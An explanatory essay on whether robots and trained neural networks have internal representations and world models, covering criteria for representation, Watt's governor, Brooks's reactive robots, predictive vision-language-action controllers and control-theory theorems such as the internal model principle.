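# Internal representations in robots and learned AI systems: the evidence, and how far self-reports can be trusted

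## What counts as an internal representation

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. A warehouse robot may store a floor plan and steer by it. A chess program keeps a record of where the pieces are. People use what the inner state stands for to explain what such systems do. They might say that the robot turned left because its floor plan shows a wall. The idea is common in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and people in all three fields have criticized it. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected representation as a basis for building robots, and a few years later the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that minds might not need it either.

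The argument matters more now that engineers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, because nobody who trains a network decides what its internal states will stand for. Do robots and learned systems need internal representations? How could an investigator find them from a system's structure and behaviour? How much weight should we give to descriptions from designers or from the systems themselves? Answering these questions requires a definition of "representation" that excludes some states.

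### Written controllers and trained networks

A programmer can write a controller by hand to keep a robot from hitting walls. The program reads the distance sensor, stores the reading under the name "distance", and turns the robot left whenever the number falls below thirty centimetres. Anyone who reads the program can trace where the number comes from and which lines depend on it.

A neural network has no such text. Programmers choose its layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part acts on the next) to improve its outputs. The network turns an input into a list of numbers, uses the weights to combine them into another list, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have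 a Mind?*, describe activations as temporary states that belong to one computation, and weights as the lasting result of training. If a language model is given the words "The cat sat on the", each word gets its own list of numbers. The lists change from layer to layer as they take in information about earlier words, and the final one gives a probability for every possible next word. A different sentence produces different activations from the same weights.

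Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can repeat any run exactly and can change any number at any moment. But they have no account of what the numbers are for, because nobody wrote one.

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation" of the input. In that sense every network has representations, so there is nothing to investigate. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word is then too broad to identify a useful category, and that seems right.

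### Three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding offers a stricter sense in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which turns conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for neural networks. In one of her examples, which is imaginary but typical, BERT, a language model from 2018, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Testing this suggestion requires first knowing what it would mean for a network to take a word for a verb.

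Harding divides the system in two. The upstream part turns an input *s* into activations *h(s)*, and the downstream part turns *h(s)* into an output. A task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. The activations represent a property *Z* of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet these conditions:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about *Z*.
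- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input.

Information has an exact measure. The entropy of a variable *X* is the average surprise at learning its value, *H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*, in bits. The conditional entropy *H(X|Y)* is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

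*I(X; Y)* = *H(X)* − *H(X|Y)*

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the robot meets a wall half the time, so that *H(X)* is 1 bit. An internal state that always matches the presence of a wall carries the full bit. One that matches nine times in ten, with errors equally common in both directions, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so carries about 0.53. A state that always indicates the opposite also carries the full bit. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the wall carries as much information about the robot's state as the state does about the wall, although nobody thinks that the wall represents the robot.

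Many internal states therefore carry information about *Z*, and the other conditions have to determine which of them count as representations. A probe, a small model that researchers train to predict *Z* from the activations, can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the system's internal state. The experimenter removes the information about *Z* from the activations, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether performance drops.

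The criteria include misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Harding counts a representation as incorrect when it leads the downstream part to treat the input as having a label it lacks, as in the story about "waltzes". Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate this criterion, too, as an experiment in which researchers copy activations that carry *Z* into a run on another input and check whether the model then predictably mistakes that input for one with *Z*.

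Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory, not necessary and sufficient conditions, though she allows that practitioners could treat them as roughly that. The misrepresentation criterion has drawn the most doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find it redundant for their own account of belief. Yetman leaves it out because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A map of Toronto that has only the highways right will serve a driver who never leaves them, and a perfect map will fail a driver who always lines up its compass rose backwards. But Harding says only that misrepresentation typically degrades performance, which these cases don't contradict. The highway map is also still wrong about the side streets, so the example doesn't count against requiring that a representation be capable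 of error.

An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something, that the system uses as a stand-in for it, and that can be wrong about it.

### The Watt governor

The standard test case is a device that James Watt borrowed from windmills in the eighteenth century to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at constant speed. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle, and the faster it spins, the higher they swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, which slows the engine. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

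Does the angle of the arms represent the speed of the engine? Van Gelder, in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), said no, and offered the governor as a model of how cognitive systems might work without representations. His leading argument is that talk of representation ought to explain something, and here it explains nothing: standard accounts of the governor never mention it. He also thought that "standing for" is too simple a relation to capture what goes on. The speed changes the angle at the very moment when the angle is changing the speed, smoothly and without distinct steps. The proper description is a differential equation:

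d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, *n* a gearing constant, *g* gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* the friction at the hinges. The first term represents the outward push on the arms, the second the downward pull of gravity, and the third the damping from friction. If the arms are at rest relative to the spindle, the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l n*²ω²), which gives one angle for each speed high enough to lift the arms. While the arms are moving, this relation no longer holds. If the engine slows abruptly, for example, the arms are briefly too high for the new speed. Van Gelder's supporters emphasize this mismatch.

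Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that an explanation involves a representation if it identifies a state that stands in for another and that some part of the machine uses for that reason, whether or not engineers use the word "representation". Van Gelder's own explanation identifies such a state. Bechtel separates the machine into parts that work on different principles: steam pressure and resistance drive the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. To understand why these parts work together, one has to treat the angle of the arms as standing in for the speed of the flywheel, and the valve mechanism as using it that way.

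Bechtel's general account also allows for the lag. He accepts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's point that a radiation alarm that only ever gave false alarms would still represent leaks, because that is its function for whoever relies on it. He treats smoothness as a matter of format. A representation can vary continuously while it is being used, and need not be stored in memory until some operation uses it.

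Harding's criteria support Bechtel's view. The angle carries information about speed, except at speeds so low that the arms hang straight down. The machine uses this information, since clamping the arms stops the valve from responding, and the engine then races when its load drops. The angle can also be wrong. If someone props the arms up while the engine is running slowly, the valve cuts the steam as though the engine were running fast.

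Many readers will feel that something is still missing, and Bechtel concedes that the governor is not a particularly interesting case. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) offers a good explanation, though its example is a row of dominoes. The second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen, and it topples the third. Yet saying that the second tile represents the first to the third adds nothing, because whatever the first tile contributed is already in the fall of the second. Talk of representation becomes useful when the inner state can occur without the thing it stands for, as when someone remembers a snake, imagines one, or mistakes a rope for one. The governor's arms almost never vary independently of the engine in this way. Philosophers call tasks that require such independence "representation-hungry". These tasks depend on things that are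 absent, hypothetical or very varied in appearance, so present sensing alone seems insufficient.

### If any mapping counts

Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, concluded that neither side could win the debate over the governor. They argued that the basic method for detecting representations in a physical system is to look for an isomorphism, a structure-preserving mapping between states of the system and states of the world, but that this method is "quite unconstrained".

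Someone free to choose the mapping afterwards can make nearly anything represent nearly anything. For example, suppose a researcher records the temperature of a cooling cup of tea every minute for an hour, and the position of a delivery van at the same times. Each temperature can be paired perfectly with the van's position at that minute, so by this method the tea represents the van. No observation can then distinguish a system that has representations from one that lacks them. Haselager and his co-authors called the whole dispute "a debate for the sake of appearance".

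The information criterion rules out the tea, because if the van drives somewhere else tomorrow, the tea will cool exactly as before and the pairing will fail. The criterion still admits a vast number of real correlations. Yetman notes that a printed map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory. The use criterion excludes the ink as something the map represents, because a driver's turns depend on where the map puts the streets and have nothing to do with ink supplies. The philosopher Nicholas Shea builds the same restriction into his theory, which requires a representation to stand in an exploitable relation to the world and take part in internal processes that serve some task.

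Experimenters can test whether a system uses an internal state by intervening on it. The 2003 verdict therefore holds when the only evidence is a mapping, and it keeps some force for systems whose internals nobody can access. It looks much weaker for a neural network in which researchers can alter any activation and observe the effect.

At least two questions remain open even so. The first is exactly what a state stands for. Biologists have known for decades that certain cells in a frog respond to small dark moving spots and drive the snap of its tongue, but they still argue over whether the cells stand for food or for small moving objects. The second is who decides that a state is wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya imagine a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". Its designers would call that an error, but the network has correctly registered wrinkles and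 cannot find out that anything went wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would reserve the word "representation" for systems that can discover their own mistakes. Few of the systems in dispute would qualify, and the governor certainly would not. On Harding's criteria, the task determines what counts as an error, which is easier to test but makes the verdict depend on whoever specifies the task.

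Something other than representations could also explain the behaviour. For the governor, the alternative is its physics. For a trained network, the usual alternative is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs with a matching output for each. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, and a system that only retrieved answers should likewise fail on new cases. Some writers suggest that language models retrieve approximately, by grouping similar inputs. A translation system with no entry for "kitty" might group it with "kitten" because the two words share letter pairs. Yetman replies that such groupings are plausibly representations of features of the input. If so, approximate retrieval also involves representations.

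### The same word in three fields

Representation is hard to define partly because different fields attach different conditions to the word. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, tried to resolve this in *Use and usability*. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it.

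Machine learning researchers often use "representation" in its loosest sense, in which any state that depends statistically on something represents it. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This definition lets engineers compare the mathematical properties of two networks' activations without first settling a philosophical question. But it doesn't allow for a representation to be wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses that swap left and right will reach to the left for an object on the right, although their visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone else's.

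Much work in neuroscience uses a stricter sense, in which a representation is information that matters to the animal, in a format the rest of the brain could read. The usual test is whether a linear decoder, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the activity, can extract that information. In this stricter sense, a representation can be wrong. Suppose a brain area responds to certain electrical sockets just as it does to faces. In the loose sense, it represents "face or socket" and is never wrong. But if its function is to detect other people, its response to a socket is a mistake.

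Philosophers typically insist that a system must actually use an internal state for it to count as a representation, and some neuroscientists agree. For example, interfering with MT, a region of the monkey brain, changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving, which is part of the evidence that MT represents the direction of motion. Computer scientists who study the insides of large models have also moved towards this standard.

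At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which sense of "representation" they use in their thinking and which they use in their papers. The answers varied widely, but nobody used a more demanding sense in their papers than in their thinking. The poll was informal, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a paper shows that information is decodable while its author believes that the system uses it. Baker and colleagues don't single out any one sense as correct, and they think the question of which states are *really* representations matters much less once the senses are distinguished. This partly concedes the point made by Haselager and colleagues, but differs in that each sense now has its own kind of evidence.

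### Explicit, central, and more than a single fact

Neuroscientists often call a representation explicit if one plausible further step of processing can extract the information, which in practice usually means that a linear decoder can read it. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but extracting its identity takes much more processing. The object's identity is therefore implicit in those signals and becomes explicit at later stages of visual processing. Whether a representation is explicit thus depends on how much processing the system reading it can do.

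"Implicit" can also describe information that is built into a system and never appears as a temporary state. Bechtel contrasts a network's activations, which are its current activity, with its weights, which hold latent knowledge. A body can also hold information in this way. A robot whose legs suit many kinds of ground may not need a state that represents the ground's texture. So a robot with no explicit representations could still hold information in many other places, such as its weights or its body.

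A representation is central if many parts of a system use it and local if only one does. A robot vacuum cleaner's map is central if the route planner, docking routine and cleaning schedule all read it. A counter inside the wheel controller that records recent bumps is local if nothing else reads it. The angle of the governor's arms is also local, since only the valve responds to it. A machine with no central representation may still have local ones.

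A world model is an internal structure from which a system can predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The governor's arms give only the present speed. No part of the machine could be used to predict the speed ten seconds after someone opened the valve by a quarter. That would require something like van Gelder's equation, together with an account of how steam and load act on the flywheel. A robot's network might similarly represent a cup's position without being able to predict where the cup will go when the gripper pushes it, so evidence that the network represents the position is not evidence that it has a world model. A world model can be incomplete. Bechtel observes that a system needs stand-ins only for those aspects of its body and surroundings that guide its behaviour, and a structure that predicts how blocks slide is a world model even if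 it contains nothing about their colour.

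## Robots built with and without internal models

A robot that does a task without an internal map shows that the task doesn't require one, at least in that room and with those sensors. A robot that finds its way with a map shows that maps work, but not that they are necessary, because someone may still build a robot that does as well without one. A mapless robot that gets lost is also weak evidence that the task requires a map, because its builders may have designed it badly.

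### Shakey and Allen

In the late 1960s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera, to move between rooms and push boxes. Its computer held a list of logical statements about where the robot and each box were and which doors joined which rooms. It also stored the conditions each action required and the statements the action would make true or false. Before the robot moved, a planning program searched for a sequence of actions that would change the list to include a given goal, such as a certain box being in a certain room. The list and the action descriptions formed a world model, because the program could use them to work out the result of a push before the robot made it. If someone moved a box after Shakey had recorded its position, the model would be out of date, and the next plan would start from a false statement.

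Rodney Brooks thought robots shouldn't work this way. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, quotes his complaint that earlier roboticists had assumed a machine could build a complete internal model of the world and then manipulate it. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can find out where a wall is by looking. In the mid-1980s his group at MIT built a robot called Allen to test this idea, adding its three layers of control one at a time.

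The first layer keeps Allen from hitting things. Once a second, twelve sonars measure the distance to nearby objects. The controller treats each echo as a force that pushes the robot away from the object and falls with the square of the distance, so a wall half a metre away pushes four times as hard as a wall at one metre. The controller adds these forces as vectors, and if the total is large enough, the robot moves in the direction of the total force. A separate reflex stops the robot when something is directly in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sits still in the middle of a room until someone walks up to it, and then moves away.

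The second layer makes Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random heading and adds it to the sum of the repulsive forces, and the robot follows the result. The third layer uses the sonars to find a distant place and sets a heading towards it, which replaces the random one. Avoiding obstacles still takes the robot off this heading, so the third layer tracks how far the wheels have carried it and corrects the course.

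Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. Each layer consists of small machines with a few internal states and a timer, joined by wires that carry short messages. The machines can't read each other's states. A higher layer can *suppress* an input to a lower one, replacing the message that would normally arrive with its own, or *inhibit* an output, blocking a message from leaving. Allen's third layer, for instance, suppresses the random headings of the second. Designers can add a new layer without rewriting the lower ones, and if a higher layer fails and stops sending messages, the lower layers' own messages get through again and the robot keeps avoiding walls.

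Allen stores no floor plan and does not compare possible routes. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a critical but sympathetic reply to Brooks, describes the idea behind such robots as exchanging representation for control. A designer who carefully arranges which behaviour takes over in which circumstances can leave out much of the stored knowledge. This approach works well enough for Allen to move around a cluttered room and reach its far parts.

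### What Brooks denied

Allen may still have internal representations. The sum of repulsive forces carries information about nearby obstacles and steers the robot. It can also be wrong, for example when a smooth, angled wall reflects the sound away and the sonar registers open space. Allen therefore meets the criteria for having a representation, though a local and short-lived one, much like the arms of Watt's governor. The third layer's record of distance travelled is a slightly stronger case, because it persists from one reading to the next and becomes inaccurate when the wheels slip.

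Brooks denied less than the title of his best-known essay, *Intelligence without representation*, suggests. He denied that his robots had a central model of the world that all their parts could consult. He denied that the messages on their wires were symbols with meanings, because they involved no variables or rules. At most, he wrote, "one number is passed from a process to another". He also denied that the robots had explicit goals. His robot Allen seems to be trying to get somewhere, but Brooks argued that this appearance emerges from simpler behaviours that have no goal.

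Müller collects several passages in which Brooks allowed for some internal representation. In a second paper from 1991, Brooks restated his thesis as a claim about "explicit manipulable internal representations", and wrote that a robot could have representations that are "partial models of the world". He also wrote that each sonar return in his robot Allen "represented a repulsive force". Müller concludes that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation, and that his machines have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI".

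The first half of that verdict seems right, but the second goes too far. Müller himself uses Frederick Crabbe's scale, which ranks robots by how far they process what they sense. At the bottom, a sensor connects directly to a motor. Further up, a robot detects simple attributes of its surroundings, then builds a simple model such as a map, then reasons over an abstract model, and at the top it models itself and other agents. Müller places most of Brooks's robots at the level of detecting attributes, a vacuum cleaner that builds a grid map one level higher, and a traditional chess-playing robot at the top two levels. By this measure Shakey and Allen differ a great deal, because Shakey's program could work out what would happen if it pushed a box and nothing in Allen could do that.

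Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, shows that a robot can use a map without a central controller. Maja Matarić built it to make and use maps within the subsumption architecture, which has no central store for anything more complex than simple numbers. As Toto wandered, it built up a graph, a network of linked points that kept track of where it had been. Brooks wrote that the robot had "both a map, and a sense of where it is on the map". The map is an internal representation because it covers places that the robot isn't currently sensing, and it would be wrong if someone rearranged the room. Toto doesn't support the view that robots can do without maps, and its builders evidently thought a map was useful.

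### Tasks that depend on what isn't there

Kirsh's reply to Brooks appeared in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as *Intelligence without representation*. Brooks and his colleagues had suggested that perhaps 97% of human activity needs only the kind of control that people share with insects. Kirsh agreed that such control could go surprisingly far. His best example is a jigsaw puzzle, which seems to require thought. A correctly placed piece stays correct whatever the player does next, so the player never has to look ahead. Players also need to find only the few features that show whether a piece fits, and if they can't tell, they can try it. Similarly, a robot in a building with ordinary doors might need to detect only a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions, without ever recognizing a door as such.

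This works when the surroundings contain enough cues to pick out a good action, and when no action that looks good now has irreversibly bad effects later. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that often fail these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, such as future dangers;
- following a recipe or taking advice, which requires understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own;
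- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot;
- creative activity, including much of language and music.

Making tea for guests involves several of these. A simple control system might pour and stir well, but someone has to work out how many cups to put out and how to stack them so that the tray can be carried safely to the parlour. Nothing visible in the kitchen determines the answer. Similarly, if a man hears that his friend has broken both legs, this changes how he uses what he later sees, because he now expects someone on crutches and can recognize his friend from far away.

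The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called these tasks "representation-hungry" in 1994. Jigsaws and standard doors don't qualify because a simple cue is enough to find the right piece or the way through.

Kirsh argues against Brooks that these tasks need concepts, which are more than internal representations as defined here. Concepts let a creature recognize a property that several things share and consider whether other things might have it too. If a state that merely varies with something in the world counts as a representation, he says, then Brooks already accepts representations. Kirsh's case for concepts rests partly on the difficulty of seeing how a creature could manage without them. He allows that a network of simple state machines might cope when the future depends on the present in a simple way, but he expects problems when what the robot senses is compatible with several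 futures that call for different actions. He also allows that a creature could be "pre-tuned to the future". This is an important exception, because evolution or a designer can build the right response into a machine that never anticipates anything.

Müller replies that people find it obvious that intelligence requires representation because they imagine a central agent inside the machine who reads the representations and decides what to do. In his view, much recent cognitive science suggests dropping that picture. He thinks decentralized machines without representations might become fully intelligent, though not conscious. But this doesn't resolve the teacup example. If a machine takes account of guests who haven't arrived yet, something in it must carry information about them, however its control is distributed, unless a cue in the kitchen or a built-in habit is enough.

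Sometimes a cue can replace an internal model, though it may take a robot to show this. In the reorientation task, an experimenter teaches an animal that one corner of a rectangular room contains food, then disorients the animal and puts it back. Rats often go to the correct corner or the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. A natural explanation is that they remember the shape of the room. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* describes how roboticists who wanted to replace representation with reaction took up the task, and cites 1998 work by Lund and Miglino as a successful demonstration.

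A reactive robot could produce the rats' pattern without storing the shape of the room. From the middle of a rectangular room, the nearest walls are the long ones. A robot that drives to the nearest wall, turns left and follows the wall to its end will always arrive at one of the same two diagonally opposite corners. The rats' choice of corners is therefore weak evidence that they store the room's shape, although they may still do so.

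In the abstract of *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks acknowledges that nothing yet built had come close to what many people dreamed of, and that critics thought this approach to building robots had too little theory behind it. The early robots had shown that some impressive behaviour needs no central model, but not how complex behaviour could get without one.

### Adding prediction to modern robots

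Roboticists can now test more directly how much an internal model helps, because they can train the same controller with and without one. Many robot controllers are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A standard VLA learns by imitating demonstrations and chooses its actions mainly from the current image. In that respect it resembles Allen, although it is far more complicated and its activations may carry many kinds of information.

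Many groups have reported that VLAs improve when they also learn to predict what the camera will see next. But these groups changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change had caused the improvement. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared four ways of adding prediction to the same controller, using the same demonstrations and training schedule.

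In all four, the network has to predict the robot's view 4, 8, 12 and 16 time steps ahead. It predicts features of each image instead of individual pixels. A separate network that doesn't change during training, usually the image model DINOv3, turns the real future images into lists of numbers *z*, and the robot's network produces its own guess *ẑ*. Training then minimizes

*L* = *L*<sub>action</sub> + *λ*(1 − cos(*ẑ*, *z*))

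The first term measures how badly the network imitates the demonstrated movements. The second is zero when the guess points in the same direction as the truth, and *λ* sets how much prediction counts (0.1 in the main tabletop runs). The four designs differ in where the prediction happens:

- **Alignment** trains the controller's existing visual activations to predict the future, using a small add-on that the engineers discard after training.
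- **Queries** add sixteen learned slots to the input, which gather information about the future for the action-producing part to read.
- A **parallel network** predicts the future alongside the main one, and the action-producing part reads its activations at every layer.
- An **external predictor** finishes its prediction first and hands over the result.

Ma and colleagues built most of their controllers on Qwen3-VL-2B, a general vision-language model with no robot training. They tested the controllers in simulation on LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera angle, lighting, instruction wording and other conditions. They also used RoboTwin 2.0, which has two-armed tasks of different lengths, and DOMINO, in which the objects move. They then gave a real robot arm four tasks, with 40 attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

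| Task | No added prediction | Alignment | Queries | Parallel network | External predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO | 96.7 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 71.8 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| RoboTwin, short tasks | 53.4 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| RoboTwin, long tasks | 30.7 | 48.8 | 57.0 | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| RoboTwin, all tasks, randomized scenes | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
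| DOMINO, moving objects | 10.6 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Real robot arm | 45.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 73.8 | 67.5 |

Prediction helped most on the kinds of task where Kirsh would have expected it to. It raised success rates by 16.5 to 26.3 percentage points on RoboTwin's long tasks, such as stacking three blocks, and by 5.5 to 8.6 points on short ones. With the real arm, the controller without prediction picked up a moving tomato in 15 of 40 attempts, and the one with a parallel network succeeded in 30 of 40. The gains on DOMINO were smaller in absolute terms, and even the best controller there failed in more than 80% of attempts.

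In other tests, prediction helped little or made performance worse. When Ma and colleagues randomized the clutter, lighting and textures in RoboTwin, three of the four designs did slightly worse on short tasks than the controller without prediction. They suggest that short tasks depend mainly on immediate visual feedback. When trained on only a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations, the query design fell to 70.1%, against 84.9% for the controller without prediction. Results also depended on what the designs predicted. Predicting features from V-JEPA 2.1, a model trained on video, gave the parallel network its best score on LIBERO-Plus, 77.8%, but left the external predictor at 70.7%, below the controller without prediction.

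Some of the improvement also comes from the extra capacity of the parallel network and its second set of features from the current image. Without any training to predict, this design scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Plus, up from 71.8%. Training it to reproduce features of the current image gave 74.0%, and training it on future images instead gave 76.2%. So only about half of the 4.4-point gain comes specifically from predicting the future. When the team repeated the training with three random seeds, the total gain averaged 5.0 points.

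Brooks worried that models would make robots slow, and the parallel network is slower, taking 136 milliseconds per decision instead of 103. Alignment adds no delay once training is over, because the predicting add-on is gone by then. It still improves most results, even though nothing in the finished controller outputs a prediction. Training may have left a predictive structure in the controller's activations, or may just have taught it to pick out more useful features of the present. We can't tell which from success rates.

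It is also debatable whether these controllers have a world model in the full sense. Ma and colleagues use the term for predicting what the camera will see as a task follows its demonstrated course. The parallel network, for example, receives the image and the instruction but no information about the action under consideration. It can predict what will happen if the task goes as usual, but it can't compare the results of pushing the cup and lifting it, the way Shakey's planner compared possible actions on boxes.

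The most useful evidence on whether controllers need prediction comes from a second controller, π0.5, which had already learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations. Without added prediction, it succeeded on 69.1% of RoboTwin's tasks in ordinary scenes, compared with 64.7% for the best Qwen-based controller with prediction. On long tasks, where prediction had helped so much before, π0.5 scored 68.2% without it, and the four designs with prediction scored between 57.6% and 68.6%. Alignment made π0.5 worse at every task length, possibly because it disturbed what the network had already learned. On long tasks in randomized scenes, however, the parallel network and the external predictor improved the score by 8.2 and 5.1 points, respectively.

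Ma and colleagues warn that π0.5 and the Qwen-based controllers differ in size, vision system and the way they generate actions, as well as in training, so no one can say which difference explains the results. Still, π0.5 wasn't trained to predict future images in these experiments, and it outperformed several controllers that were, so the added predictor isn't necessary for that level of performance. But π0.5 may have learned a world model of its own from all its demonstrations. If so, its success isn't evidence against world models. Even when a robot does better with a world model, showing that the task requires one takes a mathematical proof that rules out every controller without one.

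## Proofs that competent behaviour requires a model

Several theorems are meant to prove that competent behaviour requires a model. What each one shows depends on its assumptions about the task and on its definition of "model", which often requires much less than a world model.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their setting, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy.

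Suppose the weather around a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot, and the regulator can run a heater, do nothing or run a fan. If it heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and runs the fan on hot days, the temperature inside is always 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. Suppose we add a second, identical fan, and the regulator picks one of the two at random on hot days. The temperature is still always 20 degrees, so no regulator can do better, but the weather no longer fully determines what the regulator does.

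Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that take different actions in the same state as unnecessarily complex. If two of those actions led to different outcomes, sticking to one of them would make the outcome more predictable. So any two actions that a best regulator takes in the same state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop one of them without changing the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators therefore acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that this shows only that some good regulators are models, although the title of Conant and Ashby's paper says that all of them are.

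Even for the simplest best regulators, "model" in the good regulator theorem means only that each state of the system corresponds to an action of the regulator. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this action could be the same for every state. If opening a vent keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees in all weather, the simplest best regulator opens the vent and ignores the weather, yet it still counts as a model. The theorem also measures success by how low the entropy of the outcome is, which is an odd standard because a greenhouse that reaches 45 degrees every day meets it perfectly. The theorem doesn't require a regulator to predict anything either, because the regulator can already observe the state it responds to.

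### Cancelling a disturbance

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarizes the classical version, which covers linear systems whose parameters don't change over time. In these systems, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances completely and robustly must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

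Cruise control is a simple example. Let *x* be the car's speed minus the speed the driver has set, *u* the extra throttle and *d* the effect of the road's slope:

*dx/dt* = −*x* + *u* + *d*

On a hill with *d* = −10 and no extra throttle, the car settles 10 km/h below the set speed. A controller that reacts in proportion to the error, with *u* = −4*x*, reduces the shortfall to 2 km/h. This is where *x* stops changing, because −5*x* − 10 = 0. A stronger reaction, *u* = −9*x*, reduces the shortfall to 1 km/h. No setting removes it completely, because this controller adds throttle only while the car is too slow. Watt's governor has the same defect, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load.

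An integrator adds up its input over time. Let *m* be a running total of the shortfall, so that *dm/dt* = −*x*, and let *u* = −4*x* + *m*. As long as the car is too slow, *m* keeps growing. It can settle only when *x* = 0, and the first equation then requires *m* = 10, which exactly cancels the hill.

Any other controller that receives only the error would need something equivalent. Once the car is at the right speed, the error is zero on every hill, but the controller has to keep supplying 10 units of throttle on this hill and 6 on a gentler one. Some state inside it must therefore hold a steady value while its input is zero, which is what an integrator does. An engineer could instead measure the slope and add the matching throttle, but a small calibration mistake would leave a permanent error in the speed.

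The integrator copies the disturbance in the sense that both follow the same kind of equation. A constant slope obeys *dd/dt* = 0, and the integrator obeys *dm/dt* = 0 when the error is zero. This copy works only for a constant disturbance. If the hill steepens so that *d* falls by 1 every second, the car stays 1 km/h too slow, and correcting this requires a second integrator. A road that rises and falls in a regular wave requires an oscillator with the same frequency as the wave.

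*m* is an internal representation of the slope by the criteria used for Watt's governor, because it carries information about the slope, the controller uses it, and it is wrong for a while after the car reaches the top of the hill. It is a very simple world model, since it predicts only that the slope will stay the same.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a later version of the principle that doesn't require linear equations. It has four assumptions:

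1. The environment changes by itself, unaffected by the controller or by the thing under control.
2. The whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, changes in the controller's state no longer depend on its input.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Here, one system models another if a map *f* takes every state of the second to a state of the first and preserves how states change over time: *f*(next state of *x*) = next state of *f*(*x*). The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Concluding that it models the environment also requires the fourth. In the car example, the map takes each slope *d* to the stored value *m* = −*d*.

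Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate, and they note that many controllers violate the third. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of error has to go on reacting to the noise. They also stress that the map belongs to the theorist's description of the two systems, so the theorem doesn't identify a mechanism inside the controller that works as a model.

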